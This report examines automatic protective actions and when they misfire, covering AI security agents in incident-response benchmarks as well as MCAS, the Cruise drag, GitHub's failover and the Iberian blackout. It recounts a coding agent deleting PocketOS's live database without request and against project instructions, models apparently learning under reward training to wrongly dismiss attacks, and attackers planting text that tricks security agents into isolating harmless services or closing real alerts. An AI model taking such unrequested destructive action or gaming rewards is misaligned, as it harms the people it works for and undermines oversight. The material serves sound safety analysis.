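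The overall score is no better as a guide. The two models that scored highest in the original test, DeepSeek 3.2 and GPT-5.2, also had the most episodes with a wrong action. A correct containment earns one point and a wrong one loses half a point, so any action with more than a one-in-three chance of being right raises the expected score. Barnes warns against using this score to decide whether an agent is ready for real work.

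The test is also small, with only 40 episodes. The 95 per cent range for the error rate is about 31 to 60 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 68 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.2. The gap between those two is probably real, but the order of the models in between could easily change. The number of different cases is also unclear, because the paper lists 20 test cases at the standard level of difficulty but describes an evaluation on 40. If each case ran twice, these ranges are too narrow.

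Every episode includes a real attack, so OpenSec can't measure how often an agent would isolate computers on a network where nothing was wrong. During development, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the simulated evidence lacked realistic details about its source, which suggests that artificial tests may make agents look better than they are.

### Results from later in 2026

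The developers have since replaced all the models in that table, and later studies have had mixed results. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 794 cases built from 129 real incident patterns. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the real incidents and correctly dismissed 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. Human analysts dismiss 70 to 80 per cent, so the agent did about as well as people on this measure.

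That still leaves many false alarms where attacks are rare. If 9 per cent of the hospital's alarms are real, an agent with those rates would pass on 87 real attacks and 242 harmless events out of every 1,000 alarms. Real attacks would make up about three times the share they do in the raw alarms, but if the hospital isolated a server for each alarm passed on, nearly three in four isolations would be needless.

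Agents also tend to focus on what alerts flag. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised computers, along with alerts from a security product, and asked for a full account and a repair plan. The models reliably found the problems behind the alerts but struggled to find intrusions that had raised none. No model found and fixed everything on any of the computers. The test covered cleanup after an attack, without time pressure. During containment, an agent with the same tendency could isolate the machine named in the alert and leave the intruder active on another.

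Few studies measure timing. According to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), most assessments of security agents score only the final result, although a correct response can arrive too late to help.

### Why the faster policy contained fewer attacks

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured timing and compared automatic containment with human review. He simulated a 200-person company with computer systems based on Google's published descriptions of its own. The simulation mixes attacks with ordinary work and with harmless events that resemble attacks, such as an engineer using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combines warning signs into alerts. An AI model then labels each alert malicious, benign or in need of review, and gives a confidence level.

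The comparison covered 73 attacks. Under one policy, a person reviewed every alert. Under the other, the software isolated the suspect account or machine at once if the model classified the alert as malicious with at least 80 per cent confidence. It closed any alert that the model classified as benign, and passed the rest to a person.

Human review contained 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, and required 76 reviews a day. The automatic policy contained only 17, with a median time of 8.9 minutes, and required six reviews a day. About two of its 16 daily containment actions affected something harmless.

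The automatic policy contained fewer attacks because it also automated the decision to do nothing. When the model labelled an attack benign, the software closed the alert and nobody saw it. Only 39 of the 73 attacks had raised any alert, which limited both policies. In Canale's separate tests on those 39, the model closed every alert for between 12 and 17 attacks, depending on the version. That is about the size of the gap between the two policies (32 and 17). Here, wrongly dismissing attacks caused a larger loss than acting wrongly, which is the risk most descriptions of automatic response concentrate on.

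The speed advantage is also less clear because the two medians describe different sets of attacks. The 17 attacks may have been the obvious ones, which a person would also have contained quickly. A faster model would save very little time, because this one already answered in one to six seconds. Most of the 8.9 minutes must have passed before the alert reached the model or while a person reviewed a case it had passed on.

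Whether human review or the automatic policy is better depends partly on how long an attack would run if nobody contained it. If we assume that every attack does the same damage per minute, and treat the medians as averages, human review leads to less damage overall when that time is more than about 51 minutes. Many attacks run for much longer, as the Irish health service found. The automatic policy would do better against shorter attacks if its wrongful actions did little harm.

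Two features of the simulation probably distort the comparison. Canale models the human reviewer as a random delay based on working hours, with no stated chance of misjudging an alert. Real analysts with 76 alerts a day would miss some, as nurses surrounded by alarms do. The simulation also includes about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would face. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless oddities stayed as common, the software would still take about two wrongful actions a day but only one correct action a week, so more than nine in ten of its actions would be wrongful.

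Requiring higher confidence before the model acted didn't solve this. When Canale raised the threshold from 80 to 95 per cent, actions fell from 16 a day to 14 and wrongful ones from about 2 to 1.3, so most of the actions the change prevented would have been correct. The models' stated confidence was not very informative. On a standard measure of error in probability judgements, the smaller model scored 0.25, the same as answering "fifty-fifty" every time. Gemini 4 did somewhat better, at 0.18.

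### Deciding in advance what the model may decide

Canale then restricted the model with a fixed policy. The detection software gives each alert a risk score, and any alert scoring at least 0.9 bypasses the model and goes straight to a person. Alerts with any of a few rare and severe warning signs also bypass the model. The model may close the other alerts only if its stated confidence is at least 90 per cent.

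In three new simulations, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to a person regardless of the model's verdict, which left 25 for Gemini 4 to decide. Gemini 4 hid none of those 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It still closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

The policy explains only part of the improvement. In the earlier set-up, similar limits on the model recovered just 6 of the 17 attacks that a smaller model had hidden. The new version also used better detection software, which linked warning signs across related accounts and machines and made the largest difference in Canale's own comparison.

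The result also weakened in further tests. In three new simulations, the model hid four attacks. The whole system found 113 of 128 attacks of familiar types, but only 14 of 81 of the types that Canale had held out while tuning the detection rules. A fixed policy can stop a model from dismissing an alert, but it can't help when an attack raises no alert.

Canale tested the policy on decisions to close alerts but did not repeat the containment experiment with it. His results therefore suggest how to reduce missed containments, but they don't show whether a similar policy would also prevent wrongful ones. He concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and the action's reach is small. All of this evidence comes from one author testing an architecture he had proposed himself, mostly in an environment he built. On real login records from an American laboratory,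 his systems found the intruders only once while keeping false alarms to a tolerable number.

### Training an agent to hold back

Developers could try to use rewards to train a model to show restraint, but small differences in the rewards can move its threshold for acting. Canale trained a small model to sort alerts. It earned one point for closing a harmless alert, lost one for closing an attack, and earned half a point for sending an attack to a person. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert scores 1 − 2p on average and sending it to a person scores 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, which is a very lax threshold for dismissing a possible attack.

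Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts about attack types it had never seen. Afterwards, the share was higher in all six runs, at between 43 and 86 per cent. Canale suspects that the model had learned the incentive, but he could not confirm this. A penalty five times as large should have lowered the threshold to about 0.15, but it helped in one run and not in another. A second round of ordinary training on labelled examples reduced wrongful closures to 13 per cent.

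Barnes also tried training a small model in OpenSec. The trained model still made a wrong containment in 70 per cent of episodes, and he calls the experiment preliminary.

### Evidence planted by the attacker

An attacker who knows that an agent is defending a network can trick it into shutting down a working service. Anyone who can send the company an email or cause an entry in its logs can write something that makes a harmless computer or account look compromised. If the agent believes it, the agent cuts off the service, and the attacker never has to break in. The agent can't ignore emails and logs, because evidence of real attacks arrives the same way.

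Barnes included planted text in every scenario and counted an agent as deceived if it acted on a name that appeared only in that text. Crude text deceived agents in 0 to 7 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. Text that fitted the situation did so in 15 to 25 per cent, and the most elaborate kind in 0 to 10 per cent. The numbers of episodes are small, but no model resisted all three kinds. Sonnet 4.5, which made the fewest wrong containments overall, still acted on text that fitted the situation in a fifth of its episodes.

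Planted text can also make an agent fail to contain a real attack. In Canale's simulation, an attacker with repeated attempts got the smaller model to dismiss 56 per cent of the attacks it had not dismissed unprompted. The limits on what the model could close reduced this to 30 per cent. For Gemini 4, with fewer attempts, the figures were 17 per cent without the limits and 8 per cent with them.

Attackers can also set off fixed triggers on purpose, but they usually have to produce the condition the trigger measures, whereas an agent may respond to a mere description of that condition.

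### Agents that repair their own mistakes

Sometimes the agent itself causes the incident. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes agents check for harm after each step and respond to it. A person writes rules that specify which tool's use prompts a check, what harm to look for, and how to fix it. Under one rule, whenever an agent runs code, it checks whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, it deletes the copy and looks for others. It then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

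The researchers tried this with agents that write code, carry out household tasks in a simulated home, and use a web browser. The agents detected more than 90 per cent of the incidents they caused and repaired more than 90 per cent of those that could be repaired. They raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but that is too few tasks to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 per cent. The browser agent also failed to finish most of its safe tasks, for reasons unrelated to false alarms.

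When the researchers removed the written remedies and left each agent to work out its own, successful repairs fell from 92 to 81 per cent in the simulated home and from 98 to 77 per cent in the browser. The repairs also took about 30 per cent longer. The agents were better at recognising harm described to them than at inventing a response. But the people who wrote the rules knew from the test material what kinds of harm to expect, which they wouldn't in a new kind of crisis.

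A check after each step also comes too late when the harm can't be undone. Xiao and colleagues classify 18 of their 25 categories of coding incident as impossible to remedy, including deleting sensitive files and posting sensitive files online. After such an incident, the agent could only learn to avoid another.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, on 24 April 2026. The company's founder described the loss the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor, was doing a routine job on a test system when it found login details that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted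 the data.

The agent found an access key in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but it also let its holder delete data. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored on it. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

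Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. He treats this as a confession. The reply may well describe the error correctly, but a model writes such an answer afterwards, from the same records anyone else could read, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. The records are enough to show that the agent was at fault, because the project's instructions prohibited destructive steps that nobody had requested.

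None of the reasons for acting first applied, and the agent could have asked at any time. The mismatch was on a test system and wasn't getting worse, so a delay would have done almost no harm, while a mistaken deletion could lose the company its data.

Railway's own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) distinguishes agents from the scripts that its system was built for. A script runs the command that somebody wrote, while an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. Abdelwahab adds that people who notice a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. He gives no figures for this, and people can also persist in a mistake, as the operators at Three Mile Island did for more than two hours.

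Each company had an interest in how people saw the incident. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower keys existed, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a key. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that both companies say Railway has since recovered the data. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

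## What happens when an automatic action rests on a wrong diagnosis?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently guessed wrongly about what its command would affect. Much simpler software also acts on wrong diagnoses. Investigators can often reconstruct those errors second by second, because the software follows a fixed rule and the machine records what it measured.

The hospital's file server illustrates four ways such an action can go wrong. The software may mistake a compression job for ransomware and isolate the server. It may correctly detect ransomware but respond in the wrong way. If the system that dispenses drugs can't run without the server, isolating the server does more harm than the encryption would. A correct diagnosis may become outdated, so that the software is still cutting off computers an hour after staff removed the ransomware. Finally, the action may destroy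 the evidence that would have revealed the mistake. For example, software that wipes the server also wipes the log showing that a compression job had just started.

A defibrillator that shocks a patient for a harmless fast rhythm has simply misread the event. Larger accidents usually combine several of these failures.

### A sensor 21 degrees out

The Boeing 737 MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up further at steep angles to the oncoming air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the angle passed a limit, but only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

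MCAS, the automatic flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, took its reading from one sensor at a time. Indonesian investigators criticised this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On 28 October 2018, engineers fitted a replacement sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high and nobody noticed, according to slides published by SINTEF (2020), a Norwegian research institute.

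Flight 610 left Jakarta in that aircraft the next morning. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the flight in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots raised it with their electric trim switches, which also move the tail. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

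The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from activating. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, but only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The fault was manageable at first but became fatal because MCAS kept repeating its action. Pilots could stop or reverse a push at any time with the trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started a new one. A crew that undid 90 per cent of each push would be one whole push behind after ten rounds, and even a crew that undid all of it had only five seconds before the next. No matter how often the pilots countered the software, it did not use their corrections as evidence that it might be wrong.

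Boeing had classed an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail moving by itself but not the sensor fault behind the movement, so the test pilots had no shaking column or conflicting instruments to deal with. Boeing also followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Indonesian investigators concluded from the repeated activations that the assumptions about pilots were wrong.

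The same bad reading gave the Lion Air pilots several symptoms at once. It set off the stall warning, made the captain's speed and altitude disagree with the first officer's, and made the controls heavy. These symptoms pointed to several checklists. The one that would have stopped MCAS was for a "runaway stabiliser", a tail that keeps moving on its own. Boeing expected pilots to recognise this from continuous movement, but here the movement stopped whenever the pilots used their trim switches. Boeing also hadn't told them in its manuals that MCAS existed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, which was a sensible way to check the instruments but could not have identified the problem with the tail.

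Switching off an automatic action doesn't undo what it has already done. By March 2019, Boeing and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, had told airlines to respond to this fault with two cutout switches that disconnect the tail's electric motor. On 10 March, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to a reading 59 degrees above the right one. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But they had not fully reversed the tail's earlier movement, so it still held the nose down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. About half a minute before impact, brief movements of the electric trim suggested that the motor was on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

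Boeing later revised MCAS to compare both sensors before acting and to push the nose down only once for each high reading. The NTSB asked for safety assessments that consider all the alerts a fault can cause, and for better tools to show pilots which failure they are facing.

### The flight the night before

The previous evening, another Lion Air crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft on a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, describes how the captain compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, decided that his own was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down pushes, the captain used the cutout switches.

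A few minutes later, the captain turned the motor back on, and the pushes returned almost at once. He turned it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This was learning by acting, as Weick describes it. By making a reversible change and watching its effect, the captain learned how to stop the pushes, though not what caused them.

Very little of this reached the next crew. The flight recorder indicates that the cutout switches were back in their normal position after landing. The captain told an engineer about the conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light. He did not mention the cutout switches or the shaking column, which he thought those problems had caused. He also sent the airline a safety report that described the trim system running the wrong way. The safety department acknowledged it at around 8:30 the next morning, about two hours after flight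 610 had crashed.

The successful containment action helped hide the fault. The aircraft had arrived safely, and what the engineer heard sounded like an instrument problem. In this case people left out the evidence, but software that worked around a fault without recording it would have the same effect.

### Twenty feet in San Francisco

Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to reconstruct the collision and filed the results with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The times below count from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

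| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | It hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel has run over her, activating the anti-lock brakes |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car |
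| 5.8 | The wheel-speed readings disagree enough to register as a fault |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane to avoid her completely. Exponent concluded that a human driver probably would have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without checking.

The car's software correctly detected a collision, then used its latest tracking data to work out where the impact was. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, so it responded as it would to a side impact, by pulling over. After a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that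 lane was mislabelled on its map, so the car moved off to find a place to stop, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

A system's *safe state* is the condition it falls back to when it can't continue normally. After a minor collision, a Cruise car's safe state was often to be parked out of traffic, where nobody would run into it. Pulling over is reasonable when another car has scraped its door, but dangerous when somebody is underneath. The software's mistake about the woman's position was enough to make it choose the wrong action. It also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference, because it used the same collision responses for pedestrians and all other objects that weren't vehicles.

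The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. The DMV also accused Cruise of failing to disclose that movement, and said that the video officials saw on 3 October ended at the first stop.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the disclosures on behalf of Cruise and GM. It concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video for officials, but it could not establish which version the regulator saw. It interviewed no officials. Smith (2024) adds that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

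The law firm's report is more useful on how people at Cruise handled their own wrong diagnosis. Just after midnight, the press team drafted a statement saying that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. By about 6:45 am, senior leaders had learned that it had dragged her, but the team kept giving reporters the original account into the afternoon. One person told the investigators that leaders had decided not to amend the public statement because Cruise would lose credibility. This fits Weick's warning about people who have publicly committed themselves to an explanation.

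Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) says that the updated version would have kept the car still on 2 October. That is the company's own finding about one collision, and the report gives no figure for how often the new version would stay still when pulling over was safer. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

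### A day lost to 43 seconds

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, suffered a different kind of failure in 2018, in which its software's diagnosis was correct but stopped being true almost at once. GitHub keeps several copies of each database. It sends every change to one copy, the primary, and the others copy the change from there. If the primary becomes unreachable, a program called Orchestrator makes another copy the primary, which engineers call *failover*. Orchestrator runs in several locations, and a majority of them must agree before it acts.

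GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) reports that maintenance work at 22:52 UTC cut the connection between the main East Coast data centre and the company's network hub there. Orchestrator's other sites correctly agreed that they had lost contact with the data centre and began promoting databases on the West Coast. The connection came back after 43 seconds. GitHub's applications then started sending their changes to the West Coast.

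By then the two coasts held different data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an East Coast database had recorded 1,005 changes when the connection failed, but only the first 1,000 had reached the West Coast. After the switch, the West Coast copy recorded its own change 1,001, unrelated to the East Coast's. Copying the West Coast's data over the East Coast's would delete five changes that users believed they had saved, while copying in the other direction would delete everything users had done since the switch. One of GitHub's busiest groups of databases had 954 changes that had not reached the West Coast.

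The failover also meant that applications on the East Coast had to send most database requests across the country, and many couldn't handle the delay. Orchestrator had followed its configuration, but nobody had made sure that the applications could work after such a failover.

Engineers saw the first alerts at 22:54, and by 23:02 they had found the databases in an unexpected arrangement. By the time they could consider switching back, the West Coast databases had taken in more than 30 minutes of changes. They decided to protect the data even if the site stayed slow for longer. They paused some services, restored the East Coast databases from backups, and copied the newer changes across.

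People's forecasts were wrong too. At 06:51, the team expected to finish in about two hours because it assumed the copying would continue at a steady rate. Then users in Europe and America started their working day and added to the load. The team did not restore the original arrangement until 16:24 or clear the backlog until 23:03. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the lost connection. GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, although staff were still reconciling a few seconds of changes by hand.

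We can use the formula from the hospital server to estimate roughly whether GitHub should have waited a minute before switching. Let p be the probability that the connection stays down for longer than that. The needless failover led to about 1,451 minutes of poor service, while waiting would have meant one minute without a working primary. If both kinds of minute are equally bad, p has to exceed 99.9 per cent to justify switching at once. Even if a minute of poor service is only a tenth as bad, the threshold is above 99 per cent. These figures are based on the one failover that went badly, and GitHub did not know beforehand how long the disruption would last. But it could have discovered the problem with the applications in a drill, and it later planned to test more failures deliberately. It also decided to stop Orchestrator from promoting databases in another region.

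### Did the machines check what they had done?

The rule for chaos is to act and then sense the result. An automatic system follows this rule only if it measures something that would differ if its diagnosis were wrong, and that measurement can change what it does next. The relays in Britain's power cut met both conditions. They disconnected one block of customers, and when the frequency recovered, they didn't disconnect the next.

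MCAS kept measuring, but through the same faulty sensor. Each time it pushed the nose down, the aircraft's true angle of attack fell. The reading probably fell too, but it stayed about 20 degrees too high. Better evidence was available throughout the flight, because the sensor on the other side gave a different reading and the pilots repeatedly reversed the software's action. MCAS used the pilots' switch inputs only to time its next push.

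The Cruise car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, so it had almost no time to sense anything before moving again. One of its side cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car finally stopped because her body's resistance caused a mismatch in wheel speeds, which the software mistakenly treated as a fault in the car and responded to by ordering an immediate stop. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over.

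Orchestrator had less evidence of a problem. It was designed to ensure that every group of databases had a working primary, and after the failover each one did. The harm appeared in the applications, which it didn't control. GitHub's separate monitoring software raised the alarm within two minutes, and engineers did the rest of the sensing. But the failover became hard to reverse as soon as users' changes began to reach the West Coast, probably within seconds of the connection's return. Sensing helps people reverse an action only if it happens before the action becomes irreversible.

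Kurtz and Snowden's claim that every intervention is also a diagnostic therefore holds only if the result is used to check the diagnosis. The pilot who turned the tail's motor off and on learned something because he was watching for an effect that could have proved him wrong. The Cruise car's second movement also produced information, but the part of the software that chose the movement didn't use it.

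### Cases chosen because they failed

A defender of automation can reply that people investigate these systems only when they fail. Nobody writes a report about a failover that worked, or about a robotaxi that moved safely to the kerb after a scrape. We therefore can't estimate how often automatic actions go wrong from three disasters, though they can show how it happens.

That objection is fair, but companies often reply with figures that measure the wrong thing. Cruise described the San Francisco collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, and its chief executive reportedly called it an "edge case". But the rule that failed operates only after a collision, so its record should be measured against the number of collisions after which the car had to either pull over or stay still. That number must be far smaller. If a car had responded correctly after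 all of 30 such collisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 10 per cent, by the same calculation as for the F-16 tests.

Past successes also count as evidence only if they came from similar conditions. GitHub had never seen an internal network failure of this size. Even many successful failovers within one region would have been weak evidence of how a failover across the country would go.

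MCAS was meant for angles of attack that airliners rarely reach, so correct activations in normal service were probably very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a million reaches such an angle, and that a sensor fault produces a false reading on one flight in 100,000. Ten out of 11 activations would then be wrong, but MCAS would activate on so few flights that the safety record across all flights could still be good.

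To judge such a system, people would need a record of every activation, including those nobody complained about. The record should show what the system measured, inferred and did, and what somebody later found to be true. People would also need to know when the system should have acted and didn't, and how much harm each kind of error caused. Companies can collect some of this information by running the software without letting it act and recording what it would have done. This reveals false triggers at little expense, but it can't show what the action would have changed. A randomised trial like the one on defibrillators can show that, but it would be hard to justify for airliners.

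The record would also have to include near misses. In a tally of crashes alone, the Lion Air flight from Denpasar, which carried 182 passengers, would count as a success.

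## How can many protective actions together spread a crisis?

Machines can each measure correctly and follow their rules, yet together turn a small fault into a general collapse. This kind of failure appears only when many machines act at once, so even a complete record of one machine's activations would not show it.

Most protective actions take something out of service. A relay disconnects a generator, or a program stops sending work to a server. The people who write the rules for these actions usually assume that the fault is local and that the rest of the system can take over the work. This holds when only one unit in a hundred goes out of service. But when the same disturbance reaches many units with the same rule, they all go out of service, and the remaining units have to take over their work.

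### Ten generators

Suppose that ten generators share a town's demand of 800 megawatts equally, so each carries 80. To avoid overheating, each disconnects itself if its load goes above 95. When one generator breaks down, the other nine carry about 89 megawatts each and the town still has power. When a second breaks down, the remaining eight carry 100 each, so all eight disconnect and the town loses power. Two faults have led to the loss of all ten generators, even though the eight that disconnected were overloaded and worked as designed.

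In general, if n equal generators serve a total demand D and each has a limit L, the system survives k failures as long as:

D / (n − k) ≤ L

800 / 95 is about 8.4, so at least nine generators are needed. With fewer, the whole system fails rather than part of it, because the first overload leads to a complete shutdown.

Giving the generators different limits doesn't help much. If four of the remaining eight could carry 120 megawatts, only the other four would disconnect at first. But the four that stayed would then have to carry 200 megawatts each, so they would disconnect too.

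Cutting demand can stop the collapse if it happens soon enough. Eight generators can carry 760 megawatts, so disconnecting customers who use 40 megawatts, or 5 per cent of demand, keeps the rest supplied. If two more generators disconnect first, the remaining six can carry only 570 megawatts, and the town has to cut 230. Each generator lost adds 95 megawatts to the demand that must be cut.

An engineer who tested these generators one at a time would find that each one disconnects above 95 megawatts and stays on below that. The danger comes from how load moves between them, which a test of one generator can't measure.

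### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the causes in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout on the continental grid in which generators disconnected one after another as the voltage rose.

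Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line absorbs reactive power when heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded.

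Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. They could have varied the amount they absorbed to steady the voltage, but Spanish rules didn't require them to. The grid operator had noticed the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

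In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These measures worked, but they also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The final sequence took about a minute and a half:

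| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding begins |
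| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | Complete blackout |

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate how the first step affected the voltage. A plant running at a typical fixed setting absorbs about one unit of reactive power for every five units of output, so a reduction of 500 megawatts removed about 100 units of absorption. Losing the Granada transformer removed another 165. Each loss raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, and the lines also produced more reactive power because they were carrying less power.

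A plant's disconnection spreads if it raises the voltage at a neighbouring plant by more than that plant's remaining margin. For example, if losing one plant raises the voltage nearby by two kilovolts, every nearby plant within two kilovolts of its own limit will disconnect too. Disconnections spread this way in Spain, and also in the ten-generator town, though there the cause was excess load on the remaining generators rather than high voltage.

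### Plants that left too early

Spain's grid began with little or no margin between its highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026).

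Some plants disconnected before that. The panel found at least ten disconnections that did not meet the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026). Some plants had voltage limits that were set too low. Others disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, and Digital Substation adds that some measured the voltage at a point away from their connection to the grid. Many rooftop solar panels also switched off, which grid operators couldn't see.

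Where a plant measures voltage matters because the voltage can be normal on the main grid but too high on the plant's side of a transformer. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit. Transformers can adjust the ratio between the voltages on their two sides, but they typically wait 30 to 120 seconds before each step, so a fast rise passes through before they adjust.

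T&D World reports that the panel could not establish why most of the plants in the third group disconnected, so nobody knows how much of the collapse came from wrong settings. Correct settings might have stopped it or delayed it by a few seconds.

### Why load shedding did not stop it

Automatic load shedding had worked in Britain in 2019, and the relays in Spain and Portugal also worked as designed. Their designers had assumed that a falling frequency means too little generation, and by 12:33:19 there was too little. But the generators were disconnecting because the voltage was too high, and cutting off customers doesn't lower the voltage.

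Load shedding probably raised the voltage further. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers reduced absorption further, and it also left the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek describes this as another round of the same feedback loop, which led to more disconnections. ENTSO-E's summary, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), attributes the failure of load shedding to the overvoltage and includes the lost absorption from customers in its diagram of causes. Load shedding probably did not decide the outcome, though, because high voltage was widespread before it began.

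At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the capacity of Spain's reactors was in use, but operators had to connect the rest by hand, which was too slow to help. They had switched some of it off only minutes earlier. The panel concluded that in the last 38 seconds, only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically could have limited the rise. In its simulations, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with Europe even when the grid had much more *inertia*, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency.

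Portugal, which does require renewable plants to help control voltage, had no disconnections until 12:33:18. This fits the explanation, but the trouble began in southern Spain and voltage problems are mostly local, so Portugal would probably have avoided disconnections for a while whatever its rules were.

The plants' owners can fairly reply that high voltage destroys equipment, and that a solar farm with burnt-out inverters is no use when the grid restarts. Not every protective disconnection made things worse, either. Opening the lines to France isolated the whole failing area and stopped the disturbance from spreading further into Europe, whereas each generator that disconnected inside the area put more strain on others nearby.

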